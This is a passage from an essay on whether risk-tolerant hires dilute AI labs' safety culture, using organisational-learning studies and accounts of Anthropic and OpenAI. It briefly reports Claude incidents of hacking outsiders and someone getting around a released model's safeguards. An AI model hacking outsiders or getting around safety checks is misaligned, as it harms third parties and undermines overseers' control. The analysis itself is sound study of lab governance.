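The right remedy depends on whether recruits or leaders are weakening the culture. If recruits are, a lab could grow more slowly or make its culture interview harder to pass. If leaders are, a harder interview could make things worse by filling the company with people who agree with them.

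### The defenders' reply

Defenders of these hires can answer that safety work needs builders. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. Staff have responded by monitoring the agents' work and building tools that make it visible. Somebody who has used agents as heavily as Peter Steinberger may know better than a safety theorist where such tools are likely to fail. This is a good reason to put builders on safety work, but a much weaker one for putting them in charge of a product, as OpenAI did with Steinberger.

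The defenders can also argue that people who share an outlook miss errors. The Post's extract describes beliefs that Anthropic staff treat as obvious, such as the inevitability of AI surpassing humans. If everyone in a lab believes that, few will spend much time on whether companies and governments could prevent it. Such groups can also judge themselves too generously. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, and it later walked the letter back. A colleague with less faith in the company might have objected before the letter went out.

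But this is an argument for hiring people who disagree, and builders are only one source of disagreement. An aviation engineer or an outspoken critic of AI companies would also bring a different outlook. A builder who thinks the lab is too slow may be right about particular rules, and the lab should want to know which of its checks are useless. But it probably already hears the general case for moving faster from its customers and investors.

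## The view that founders and competition matter more than hires

If the third camp is right that founders and competition determine how much risk a lab will accept, a lab that turned away every risk-tolerant builder would take roughly the same risks as one that hired them.

### The cautious founders were builders themselves

Several of Anthropic's founders helped build the largest language models of their day at OpenAI before they started a company known for caution. A critic of Anthropic describes this history in a long forum post about eight people who worked together at OpenAI and later founded, led or advised Anthropic. Most of them worked directly on GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the model behind ChatGPT, helping to release them or scale them up, which means training a bigger model on more data with more computing power.

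Much of the post's evidence comes from Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*. In Hao's account, Dario Amodei came to language models partly through safety research. One of his teams had taught a simulated figure to do backflips by having people judge its attempts, and he wanted to try the method on a model that could discuss human values. After GPT-2, he argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately. For GPT-3, he wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when researchers thought a few dozen chips was a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale more gradually, but other leaders, including Sam Altman, backed Amodei, and he soon became a vice president of research.

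In January 2020, four of Anthropic's seven future founders co-wrote a paper on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as its size, data and computing power grow. The critic complains that this paper and the GPT-3 paper showed competitors how to improve their own models.

Members of this group went fast because they expected that someone else soon would if they didn't, and they hoped a lead would give them time to make the models safe. They also worried about a "hardware overhang", in which developers hold back while chips improve and somebody can later scale up very suddenly. Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI and later became an Anthropic trustee, still thinks this effect was real, and guesses that it outweighs all the extra work safety researchers could have done if AI had advanced more slowly.

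The critic answers that buying more chips leads manufacturers to make more, which undercuts the overhang argument. The critic also cites Google as evidence that someone else would not have done it as soon. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design these models use, but its executives turned down a proposal to pool computing power for one giant model and changed their minds only after ChatGPT alarmed them. This is good evidence that GPT-3 was not about to appear elsewhere. The critic estimates that OpenAI brought ChatGPT-like products forward by at least a few years, but admits that this is a guess.

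The critic also says the post "is not a balanced analysis", leaves out good things that Anthropic's people have done, and gives little or no weight to their safety research. The critic acknowledges that others drove the work on GPT, including Ilya Sutskever, who officially directed the scaling. Since Altman also wanted to be as ambitious as possible, OpenAI might well have built something like GPT-3 without Amodei.

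Even with those caveats, the record weakens the case that careful founders let careless recruits in. Some of Anthropic's founders plausibly counted as risk-tolerant builders at OpenAI in 2019, at least compared with colleagues who wanted to go more slowly. The founders can't count as risk-tolerant at Anthropic because they set the norm there.

Amodei's position in 2019 also looks a lot like Anthropic's in 2026, when the company built its Mythos-class models quickly and then withheld them from general release for some months. Thousands of people joined Anthropic between those decisions. The simplest explanation for the resemblance is that the same person was in charge, although two decisions are weak evidence.

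### How belief in one's own caution can license aggression

A lab whose staff all worry about catastrophe may still race, because they think it would be worse if someone else won. Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, describes this in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left about three months before publishing the letter, partly because of doubts that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

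Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But in Zarkesh's account, altruism can make compromises on safety easier to justify, because altruists who believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have a reason to keep it ahead. Zarkesh was disturbed that the company needed such strong reasons before it would risk falling behind.

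Suppose, for illustration, that a founder puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if a rival builds superintelligence first and 10% if their own lab does. Making their lab ten percentage points more likely to be first would then cut the overall risk by one point, so the founder could accept almost a point of added risk to achieve it. If the rival's founder believes the same about their own lab, both labs accept the added risk and neither becomes more likely to be first.

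According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing forward as desirable. The early part of this change happened quickly. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not wish to advance the rate of progress in capabilities. A month later TechCrunch reported on a leaked pitch to investors for a model ten times as capable as the best then available, which would require spending a billion dollars over 18 months. Anthropic has grown so much since then that very few of its current staff could have worked on that plan.

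Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, reached a similar view from outside the company. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), he argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. Anthropic had called Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release, then released Fable, a version with safeguards, in June 2026. Somebody apparently found a way around the safeguards soon afterwards, and the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic shut the models down for every customer to comply, but argued that the method had exposed only minor, already known weaknesses.

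Thompson asks why Anthropic would release a model it considers so dangerous, and then fight a government that restricts it. Thompson has some sympathy for cynics who say the warnings are marketing, but finds the company's behaviour understandable on economic grounds and thinks Anthropic stands out in how it justifies that behaviour. A passage quoted in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, a page on the writer Molly White's website, goes further, saying the justifications work because "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications". On that reading, the staff sincerely think that nobody else takes superintelligence seriously enough.

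The Washington Post's interviews with more than a dozen people, excerpted on Slashdot, give similar evidence. The former employee who said staff think it responsible to acquire more power also described their attitude as "We're going to put on our capes". Staff call themselves Ants and joke that Amodei's regular talks are "Dario Vision Quests". He told staff in a 2022 memo that there was a 20 to 30 percent chance that AGI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity. People who believe that, and that their leader knows best, have a strong reason to want their company ahead of its competitors.

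A weakness of this explanation is that it fits almost anything Anthropic might do. The company's sense of responsibility could explain why it felt entitled to release a model or why it held one back. Ordinary commercial motives would also explain the release of Fable. Zarkesh's letter is better evidence than the outside commentary because it describes how people inside the company argued about decisions, but it is the view of one person who had decided to leave.

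### How competition pushes labs the same way

The argument from competition applies whatever anyone believes. Training a frontier model takes more money than any founder has, so a lab needs investors and cloud companies, which expect a return. A lab that gives up revenue for safety will find it harder to pay for its next model. If it keeps doing so, it falls behind and leaves the frontier to labs that didn't make that trade.

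Thompson's account of the economics suggests that AI labs face severe competitive pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models, which developers of open models, mostly Chinese, then imitate and turn into a commodity. If models become interchangeable, the money will go to the companies that deal directly with users. Any lab in that position has reason to launch products quickly, regardless of who its engineers are.

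Anthropic now also has public shareholders. Nolan reported that its market value was about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1 trillion just over a week later. Its prospectus had warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning may help the company defend a later decision to delay a product for safety reasons, but it won't stop shareholders from selling.

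The best-known test of investors' power came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered him and his colleagues jobs, most of the staff threatened to follow, and he was back within days. People often cite this as proof that money has more power than formal governance. It is also evidence that it matters whom a lab has hired, because Microsoft's offer was so powerful only because the staff were willing to take it. If most of them had sided with the board, the result might have been different.

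Labs may grow alike even without pressure from the market. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. They set ordinary market competition aside and described three other causes:

- **Pressure.** Organisations adapt to the demands of governments and of others they depend on. Frontier labs rely on a small number of chip makers, cloud companies and large investors.
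- **Imitation.** When nobody is sure what works, organisations copy whoever seems to be succeeding. After ChatGPT, Google merged its two main AI groups and had them build Gemini.
- **Shared professional norms.** People in a profession train in similar places, belong to the same networks and bring the same ideas about good work to each employer.

DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to become more alike when they depend heavily on the same suppliers and are uncertain which methods will achieve their goals. Both conditions hold for AI labs. DiMaggio and Powell also thought that organisations could converge without getting better at their work, so the fact that every lab follows a practice is weak evidence that the practice is wise.

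Staff who move between firms are one of the channels in this theory, because they carry methods and norms with them. Hao reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had been a research lead in OpenAI's safety group, joined DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo there arguing for scaling up language models. It took the success of a competitor's model, GPT-3, for DeepMind to put more resources into the idea. Irving was also a safety researcher, so a lab that screened out only risk-tolerant builders would still have received the memo.

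If DiMaggio and Powell are right, a single recruit matters little, because someone else would soon bring in a rival's methods. The steady movement of staff between labs could still matter a lot.

### What competition cannot explain

Labs with the same rivals have behaved differently in ways that are hard to explain by market competition, which suggests that competition alone does not determine how a lab behaves.

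The clearest difference between Anthropic and OpenAI came in 2022. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude that spring and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November. Both companies wanted to stay at the frontier and both needed money, so something other than competition made Anthropic wait. By March 2023, Anthropic had begun deploying Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Its founders could choose to delay the release, but ChatGPT's launch helped determine how long the delay lasted.

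Google's slowness before ChatGPT is also a problem for the competition argument. Hao found that hardly any companies or investors, in Silicon Valley or China, put huge sums into scaling until ChatGPT showed that scaling could be profitable. So competition can't have forced OpenAI's leaders to build GPT-3. They chose to build it, which helped create the race that now constrains everyone. Founders probably have the most freedom early on, before rivals have seen that something is profitable and before the company has big bills.

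Critics of Anthropic also see continuing differences between it and other labs. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but says its models are obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways, in that they less often act against what people want. CA23 also thinks Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. The first difference may be partly commercial, since customers will pay for a model that behaves well. The second is harder for the third camp to explain, because it would mean that one lab's choices changed how others compete. Even so, CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to use for making its most powerful models safe, which would leave its founders little room to act on their intentions.

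Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that the leaders of AI companies use competition as an excuse. According to Soares, they say they can't stop AI development but can race more safely than the others. Soares isn't sure whether that is moral, but argues that anyone who takes on building superintelligence has an even greater duty to do everything they can to "change the circumstances".

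Soares thinks Amodei has fallen short of that duty. When the journalist Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei instead discussed whether Jacob Coxon's resignation had mainly been about Anthropic. According to Soares, the closest he came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". That suggests a much lower risk than the 20 to 30 percent in the 2022 memo, though he may have become more optimistic since. Amodei had also called for slower progress at the frontier that month, and at the stock market launch he promised to pace the company's work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. So he has made some effort to change the circumstances, and the dispute is over whether he has done nearly enough, given how dangerous he believes AI to be.

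The two parts of the third view are also in tension, because the more a lab's behavior depends on its founders, the less it depends on competition. Soares's criticism makes sense only if founders have some freedom, and the evidence from 2022 suggests that they do.

The founders' influence is harder to separate from that of their staff. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so its caution in 2022 could have come from either group. Mowshowitz credits the company with having "hired and worked to establish" a relatively strong safety culture, though he still considers it inadequate. The Post reported that Anthropic gave its culture interview even to applicants for back-office and policy jobs, and that a hiring manager joked to an unsuccessful candidate that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". The founders evidently thought it mattered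 whom they hired. The third camp can reply that this only shows the founders' power, since they decided what the interview tested. But a culture that depends on such screening could also change if the company relaxed it.

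## How a culture absorbs newcomers or is changed by them

Interviewing applicants about their values is one of several ways a workforce comes to think alike. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that an organisation's character comes mostly from the people in it, and that those people grow more similar over time. People apply to places they expect to suit them (attraction), the organisation hires those who seem to fit (selection), and those who don't fit leave (attrition). Psychologists call this the *attraction-selection-attrition* theory. Under this theory, founders have a lasting influence because they choose the first staff, who then help choose the next.

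If Schneider is right, most builders who would clash with a cautious lab never apply, fail the interview or soon quit. But the same processes can make a lab less cautious. Once a lab is best known for its revenue, it will attract people who care about revenue. They will interview the next applicants, and eventually the employees who worry about safety will be the ones who don't fit. So we can expect the staff to grow more alike without knowing whether they will end up cautious or risk-tolerant.

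Tests of the theory have had mixed results. *Do People Make the Place?*, a test of the attraction step, examined people choosing between job offers from the same two organisations. If people choose places that suit them, those who picked one employer should differ in personality from those who picked the other. The two groups differed in their need for achievement but not in the other needs measured. This is weak support, although both organisations had already selected everyone in the comparison, which may have removed many of the differences.

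In *Organization and Occupation Influences in the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Process*, Schaubroeck, Ganster and Jones (1998) studied 681 people in five organisations and found that the personality differences between people who meant to leave and people who meant to stay depended on the kind of work as well as on the employer. In a lab, the engineers who ship products may therefore come to resemble engineers at other companies more than they resemble the lab's safety researchers.

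### Do newcomers adapt?

Research mostly suggests that recruits adapt, and that those whose values start out closer to the organisation's adapt faster. *Matching People and Organizations* (Chatman, 1991) followed 171 entry-level auditors through their early careers at eight of the largest American accounting firms, and compared each auditor's values with the firm's. Recruits whose values matched the firm's at the start adjusted more quickly, were more satisfied and stayed longer. Those who went through the most vigorous socialisation also ended up fitting the firm better.

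These findings are encouraging for a lab that screens applicants and then works hard to teach its culture to the ones it hires. But new auditors have little power and a lot to learn, so they have strong reasons to adopt their firm's ways, while a founder who arrives with a successful product and a loyal team has much less need to adopt the lab's.

Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Enculturation Trajectories*, observed adaptation in much more detail, using every internal email that 601 full-time employees of a mid-sized American technology firm sent one another over five years, about 10.24 million messages. Software sorted the words into 64 categories, such as pronouns, negations and swearing, which reflect a person's style more than the subject of the email. For each employee in each month, the researchers compared the share of each category in the emails the employee sent (O)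 with its share in the emails the employee received (I).

Their measure of the difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ KL(O‖M) + ½ KL(I‖M)

M is the average of O and I. KL(O‖M) is the sum of O × log₂(O/M) over all categories, and it grows as O departs from M. JS is 0 if the employee writes exactly as their colleagues do and 1 if the two have no categories in common. The researchers defined cultural fit as −log(JS), so a higher score means a closer match.

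New employees started well below the firm's average fit and typically reached it by the end of their first year. Those who didn't adapt tended to lose their jobs. Employees with low fit (the 5th percentile) had a 46% chance of being pushed out within three years, four times the chance for those with median fit. Ordinary employees with high fit (the 95th percentile) had a 48% chance of becoming managers in that time, 1.5 times the chance for those with median fit and 2.7 times the chance for those with low fit.

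If a lab works like this firm, builders will usually have to adapt before they gain power, which supports the case for hiring them. However, this applies to people who work their way up. A lab that recruits someone directly to run a product skips the years in which colleagues would have decided whether to accept them.

The firm's head of personnel told the researchers that the firm strongly emphasized hiring for cultural fit, yet newcomers varied widely in how well they fit at the start. How fast they adapted in the first six months mattered at least as much as their initial fit. Recruits with low initial fit who adapted quickly were less likely to be pushed out than recruits with high initial fit who adapted slowly. In a culture interview, an interviewer might therefore learn more by asking a builder about a time they changed how they work than by asking what they believe now.

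There are several reasons to be careful in applying this to AI labs:

- **Style is easier to copy than belief.** Swearing was the category in which alignment mattered most at this firm. A builder could pick up a lab's tone within a year and still think its launch reviews are a waste of time. Srivastava and colleagues accept that some people put on a front, though they argue that this is tiring and that people often resolve it by changing their minds or leaving.
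- **The measure can't tell who adapted to whom.** If a new vice president arrives and everyone starts writing like them, the vice president's score rises just as it would if they had adapted to everyone else. For the dispute about builders, this is exactly the difference that matters.
- **It is one firm, and few people left.** The estimates of who leaves rest on 68 employees pushed out and 56 who quit.

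In *Alignment at Work*, Doyle, Goldberg and colleagues estimated how much one person's choice of words influences another's, to see who adapts to whom. Their method also separates internalisation, in which people take on the group's norms as their own, from self-regulation, in which they adjust their behaviour to suit the people around them. A lab could apply the method to its own messages to see whether a prominent hire was picking up its language or spreading their own, though words about launches and testing would be more informative than swearing.

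The email study also found that people who later quit had at first adapted as well as colleagues who stayed, but their fit declined from about halfway through their time at the firm. This pattern remained after the researchers controlled for how much the firm's own language changed from month to month, so at that firm it was mostly the people who changed, rather than the culture. The same check at an AI lab would help show whether its departing safety staff or the lab itself had changed.

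### Why fast growth doesn't always weaken a culture

Newcomers at the email firm were joining an established company. In a lab that doubles in a year, many of the colleagues newcomers copy are also new, so one would expect the culture to weaken. The organisation scholars J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll built a computer simulation in 1991 to study this kind of problem, and developed it further in *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (2021, first published in 2006).

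Every simulated employee has a level of enculturation, meaning how fully they have taken on the culture that management wants. The simulation then repeats three processes:

1. **Hiring.** New people join. The more selective the company is, the higher their starting levels.
2. **Socialisation.** Managers and colleagues influence each person, whose level changes as a result.
3. **Turnover.** Some people leave. Those who fit badly are more likely to go, which Harrison and Carroll call alienation.

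Simulated cultures often became stable although people kept arriving and leaving. Under some conditions, rapid growth and high turnover even helped to stabilise them.

Turnover can strengthen a culture when people who aren't committed to it are more likely to leave. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 employees are committed to its culture. In a year, 5% of the committed employees leave and 30% of the others do, so 57 committed and 28 uncommitted people remain. The company hires 15 replacements, of whom only 6 are committed. It now has 63 committed employees, three more than before, even though the recruits were less committed as a group than the original staff.

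Growth can help because recruits are easier to influence than veterans. In the email study, people changed most in their first year. A fast-growing company has many employees at that stage, so a determined management can shape a large part of the workforce at once. But the same openness would help a determined group of builders if they ran the newcomers' teams.

In an interview about the book, Carroll told LaPlante (2006) that selective hiring, socialisation by management and alienation had the strongest effects on how well merged companies integrate. In this model, making it clear to people that they don't fit, so that they leave by choice, is an effective way to build a uniform organisation. Carroll advised caution about that result because it depends on the model's assumptions. An AI lab has another reason for caution, since the people who feel unwelcome could easily be the ones who raise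 objections.

In simulations of mergers, however, growth slowed the blending of the two workforces, while shrinking sped it up. The workforces also blended faster when the buyer was much larger than the company it bought, so a lab with thousands of employees should find it fairly easy to absorb a startup of twenty. Real mergers can still go badly, and LaPlante gives the example of Compaq's merger with Digital Equipment. Compaq concentrated on high volume and getting to market fast, while Digital had long, complicated sales cycles. The clash contributed to Compaq losing its place as the leading computer maker to Dell.

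Carroll also complained that people "make up any number of stories" about why two cultures will combine well. Some say a merger will work because the companies are alike, and others say another will work because the companies' differences complement each other. Arguments for hiring builders can have the same fault. A lab can defend one hire by saying that the person shares its values, and the next by saying that it needs somebody who thinks differently, so that no hire could count as evidence of bad judgment.

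A group's influence doesn't depend only on its size. Carroll and Harrison, in *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, simulated an organisation in which everyone influences everyone else, but some pairs influence each other much more than others. The strength of that influence changes with how culturally similar the two people are. If people listen more to those who resemble them, a team hired together may keep its old habits longer than it would if the lab split its members among different teams.

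The result can be gloomier under other assumptions. In a model by Cordes, Richerson and Schwesinger, small firms can sustain a cooperative culture, but cooperation deteriorates rapidly once a firm passes a critical size. That size depends on how employees learn from one another and on the limits of human cognition. So we can't conclude from simulations that a lab will keep its culture as it grows, but they do show that growth alone is poor evidence that a lab has lost its culture.

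### When the organisation learns from its newcomers

Harrison and Carroll's simulation mostly treats the culture as fixed, with people adopting it to varying degrees. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) lets the culture change in response to its members, so its model is a better guide to how builders might capture a lab.

March represents the world as 30 questions, each with two possible answers, one of them right. Each of 50 employees has an answer, or no opinion, on every question. The organisation has a *code*, which is its body of accepted answers, stored in rules, norms and procedures. At the start the code has no opinion on anything. In each period two things happen:

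1. **Employees learn from the code.** Wherever an employee disagrees with the code, they switch to its answer with probability p₁, which measures how effective socialisation is.
2. **The code learns from the best-informed employees.** March picks out everyone who is right on more questions than the code is. If most of this group disagree with the code on some question, the code may switch to their answer. The chance that it stays the same is (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where p₂ is how readily the code learns, and k is the number in the group who disagree with it minus the number who agree.

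For example, if p₂ is 0.5 and all three members of the group disagree with the code, the code has a one in eight chance (0.5³) of staying the same.

Nobody in the model observes the world directly. The code improves only by copying the beliefs of people who are right more often overall, including their mistaken beliefs.

March ran each version 80 times. The organisation's knowledge ended up highest when its code was updated quickly and its employees adopted the code slowly. Adopting the code quickly helps an employee at first, because the code is usually more accurate than the average employee's beliefs. But once everyone has adopted it, nobody disagrees with it, so it can't improve further.

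New recruits can solve this problem. On average they know less than the people they replace, but what they know overlaps less with what the organisation already accepts, and some of it is right. In one test, each right answer had a 2% chance of changing each period. Without turnover, the organisation's knowledge rose at first, then fell until it was no better than guessing. When a tenth of the staff were replaced each period, it stayed at a moderate level.

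This argument for hiring outsiders is better than the usual one about fresh perspectives, because it explains why a recruit can be useful while being wrong more often than the existing staff. It also gives a reason to worry about culture interviews. As March points out, recruits who are already close to the code contribute less to improving it. AI changes quickly, so a lab whose staff all agree with one another could keep following rules meant for models it stopped building two years ago.

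March's results on slow socialisation are about the long run, though. A lab that needs every engineer to follow its security rules this week can't wait years for the benefits of disagreement. It could require newcomers to obey the rules at once but leave them free to argue that the rules are wrong. March's model doesn't include this option because it deals only with beliefs.

The model's most important assumption for this dispute is that everybody can be scored against the right answers to all 30 questions. A real lab has to decide for itself whose judgment has proved best, and sales and benchmark scores are much easier to see than avoided catastrophes.

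To see what difference this makes, suppose that 20 of the 30 questions are about capability and revenue, and the other 10 are about safety. The numbers of right answers below are invented:

| | Capability and revenue (20) | Safety (10) | Total (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's code | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| A builder | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| A cautious employee | 11 | 9 | 20 |

If the lab could score all 30 questions, the builder and the cautious employee would both outperform the code, and the code would learn from both. Suppose the lab has three of each, and the builders think it tests its models too much while the cautious employees agree with the current amount. The two groups cancel out, so k is zero and the code doesn't change.

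If the lab scores only capability and revenue, the builders score 17 to the code's 12, and the cautious employees score just below the code. The code then learns only from the builders on every question, including the safety questions, which they get right less often than the code does. With p₂ at 0.5, the lab has a seven in eight chance of adopting the builders' view of testing in a single period, although nothing has shown that they are right about testing.

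The lab in this example can become less safe without anyone arguing against safety or wanting that result. Managers copy the methods of the team that is doing best, and they adopt its attitude to testing too. A lab could reduce the danger by giving credit for work that cautious people do well, such as finding a serious fault before launch, or by refusing to treat commercial success as evidence of good judgment about safety.

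Competition may push labs towards hiring builders. In a second model, March considers organisations that compete to come first, each with a performance that varies by chance around an average. Against a single rival, only a higher average improves the odds of winning. As the number of rivals grows, variability matters more, because the winner among many will probably have done exceptionally well. March suggests that newcomers with unusual skills or attitudes can increase both the average and the variability.

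A lab with several strong rivals therefore has a reason to hire people whose results are unpredictable. But greater variability also makes very bad results more likely, and a brilliant product doesn't cancel out a catastrophe. So hiring these people can help the lab win while working against its stated purpose, even if its managers fully understand the risk.

### A worked model of dilution

Simple arithmetic can show how growth, hiring and socialisation combine. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for any lab. Commitment to the lab's safety mission runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and the model needs five quantities:

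- **c** is the average commitment of the existing staff.
- **h** is the average commitment of newcomers when they arrive.
- **g** is the share of staff at the end of the year who are new.
- **s** is the fraction of the gap between newcomers and existing staff that newcomers close through socialisation.
- **r** is the fraction of that gap by which existing staff drift towards the newcomers.

The gap at the start of the year is c − h. Existing staff lose a fraction r of their lead over the newcomers' starting point, so they finish the year (1 − r)(c − h) above h. Newcomers finish s(c − h) above h. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the staff gives the new gap between the average employee and the next year's recruits:

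(c − h)[(1 − g)(1 − r) + gs]

Suppose that c is 0.9, h is 0.5 and g is 0.6. If nobody leaves, this is a company growing to two and a half times its size every year, which is extreme but not absurd for an AI lab. If newcomers close half the gap (s = 0.5) and existing staff don't drift at all, the part in square brackets is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The gap falls from 0.4 to 0.28 in the first year, so average commitment falls from 0.9 to 0.78. Repeating the calculation, with the new average as the next year's c, gives the first row of this table:

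| Socialisation (s) | Drift of existing staff (r) | After year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

In the first row, average commitment falls by more than a quarter in three years, even though no existing employee changes their mind and every newcomer becomes more committed after joining. The fall comes entirely from dilution. Somebody inside the lab might not notice it, since their longtime colleagues would think as before and every recruit would seem to be improving.

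Strong socialisation prevents most of the loss in commitment. When newcomers close 90% of the gap, commitment is still about 0.83 after three years. If newcomers also influence existing staff (drift), it falls to 0.75, so drift can undo a good part of what socialisation achieves. The lab still ends up more committed than one with weak socialisation and no drift.

A lab could also try growing more slowly or hiring more committed people. In the first row, halving g to 0.3 would leave commitment at 0.75 after three years, and raising h to 0.7 would leave it at 0.77. These changes aren't equally easy to make, so we can't tell from the model which is best. Raising h might mean turning away most of the best engineers, while growing more slowly might mean losing the lead that the race to the top depends on.

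We can treat commitment as the share of staff who would review a launch carefully, and again assume that each launch has three randomly chosen reviewers. Over three years, the share of launches that get no careful review then rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 21 in the first row and about one in 200 in the second.

Unless newcomers close the whole gap, average commitment keeps falling towards the level at which people arrive. Without drift, half the original lead is gone after about two years if newcomers close half the gap (s = 0.5), and after about eleven years if they close 90% of it (s = 0.9). Strong socialisation therefore mainly delays the decline. That may be enough for a lab whose leaders expect the most dangerous decisions to come within a few years, but it won't preserve a culture indefinitely unless the lab also finds recruits who share it.

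A value of 0.9 for s may be too high for beliefs about catastrophe. Recruits in the email study caught up with their firm's average writing style within a year, which would put s close to 1 for style, but these beliefs probably change more slowly, and Nick Joseph's took years. Socialisation is also likely to weaken as growth speeds up, because when 60% of the staff are new, most of a newcomer's colleagues are new too. The model treats s and g as independent, so it makes fast growth look safer than it is.

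The model can produce strange results because it makes each existing employee drift by the same amount whether they have one new colleague or a hundred. With s at 0.9 and r at 0.2, halving g to 0.3 lowers commitment after three years from 0.75 to 0.73, because a slower-growing lab has more existing employees to drift. In reality, a few recruits scattered through a large lab would probably cause very little drift.

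The model also leaves out departures, which could move the average either way depending on whether careless recruits or worried veterans quit. It uses one number for commitment, although worry about catastrophe and care over everyday work don't always go together. It also omits outside events, such as a serious accident, which might suddenly raise everybody's commitment, or a rival's successful launch, which might lower it.

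Most importantly, the model leaves out power. It counts everyone equally, but a few senior hires can outweigh many junior ones. In a lab of 100 people, all with a commitment of 0.9, suppose five managers decide what to launch, and the lab replaces two of them with builders whose commitment is 0.3. Average commitment across the lab falls only to about 0.89, so a staff survey would show almost no change, but the average among the five managers falls to 0.66.

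Concentrated power can protect a culture in the same way. If committed founders keep launch decisions for themselves, those decisions can stay cautious even if the staff's average commitment falls to 0.64 or lower. The founders would still depend on that staff to run the tests, notice problems and report what they find.

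## What studies of other industries found

Any model of how a culture changes needs an estimate of how strongly newcomers influence their colleagues. Researchers have looked for that influence in several industries outside AI. The strongest evidence is about financial advisers, because mergers gave many of them new colleagues they hadn't chosen.

### Misconduct among financial advisers

Financial advisers who cheat their clients have often worked with others who did the same. After Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage with a reputation for fraud, was forced out of the industry, many of its advisers moved to other firms, where their new colleagues soon began committing similar frauds, according to a draft of *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015). FINRA, which regulates American brokers, has extra requirements for firms that employ many people from disciplined firms.

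Misconduct may cluster within a firm because bad habits spread between colleagues, because dishonest people choose the same employers, or because weak supervision lets everyone get away with more. Only the first explanation would mean that a hire changes the people around them. William Gerken told the University of Kentucky that it is usually hard to separate contagion from "a 'birds of a feather' explanation".

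In the published version of the paper, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) separated these explanations by studying mergers between advisory firms. A simplified version of their example goes like this:

1. Firm A and Firm B each have an office in Atlanta and another in Boston.
2. Some advisers in Firm B's Atlanta office have records of misconduct. Everyone else at both firms has a clean record.
3. The firms merge and combine their offices in each city.
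4. Firm A's Atlanta advisers now work alongside people with records, while Firm A's Boston advisers do not.
5. The researchers compare how those two groups of Firm A advisers behave afterwards.

Both groups of advisers had chosen the same employer and went through the same merger, so neither the choice of employer nor the merger itself can explain a difference between them. The firms' reasons for merging can't explain it either, unless the firms chose each other because of what was happening in particular branches. The researchers counted the new colleagues' misconduct in the three years before the merger and the advisers' own misconduct in the three years after it, so the advisers couldn't have caused the misconduct counted for their new colleagues.

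The study covered 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011. It defined misconduct as a substantiated customer complaint, such as one that an adviser had traded without permission, traded excessively to earn commissions, or lied about an investment. It did not count losses from honest recommendations as misconduct.

Advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct after a merger if their new colleagues had an above-average rate of past misconduct. But misconduct was rare. In the 2015 draft, which has a nearly identical estimate of 38%, about 1.8% of advisers at the merging firms committed misconduct in the three years after the merger. If 18 in every 1,000 advisers would have a substantiated complaint against them without such colleagues, about 25 in 1,000 would with them.

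An adviser's own past was a much stronger predictor. Within three years, about 15.2% of advisers who had committed misconduct before the merger committed it again, while 1.65% of those with no earlier misconduct committed it for the first time. This fits the opponents' expectation that builders will keep their old habits, although most past offenders had no new substantiated complaint. A lab trying to predict a builder's behavior should probably start with the builder's record.

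A single offender could also make a group count as high-risk. The average rate of past misconduct was 1.14%, so one person with a record put any incoming group of up to 87 advisers above average. Most groups were much smaller.

To check whether the result could be due to chance, the researchers randomly assigned each adviser to one of the merged firm's branches and reran the analysis, repeating this 5,000 times. None of the random assignments produced an estimate half as large as the real one. The result also held when they compared branches of the same firm in the same county, where advisers worked in much the same local economy.

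Advisers didn't need authority to influence their colleagues. The estimated influence barely changed when the researchers left out everyone qualified to supervise, and a supervisor's past misconduct had no clear effect of its own. The effect was about as large for advisers at the buying firm as for those at the firm it bought. A lab that acquires a startup therefore can't assume that its staff will influence the newcomers without being influenced by them.

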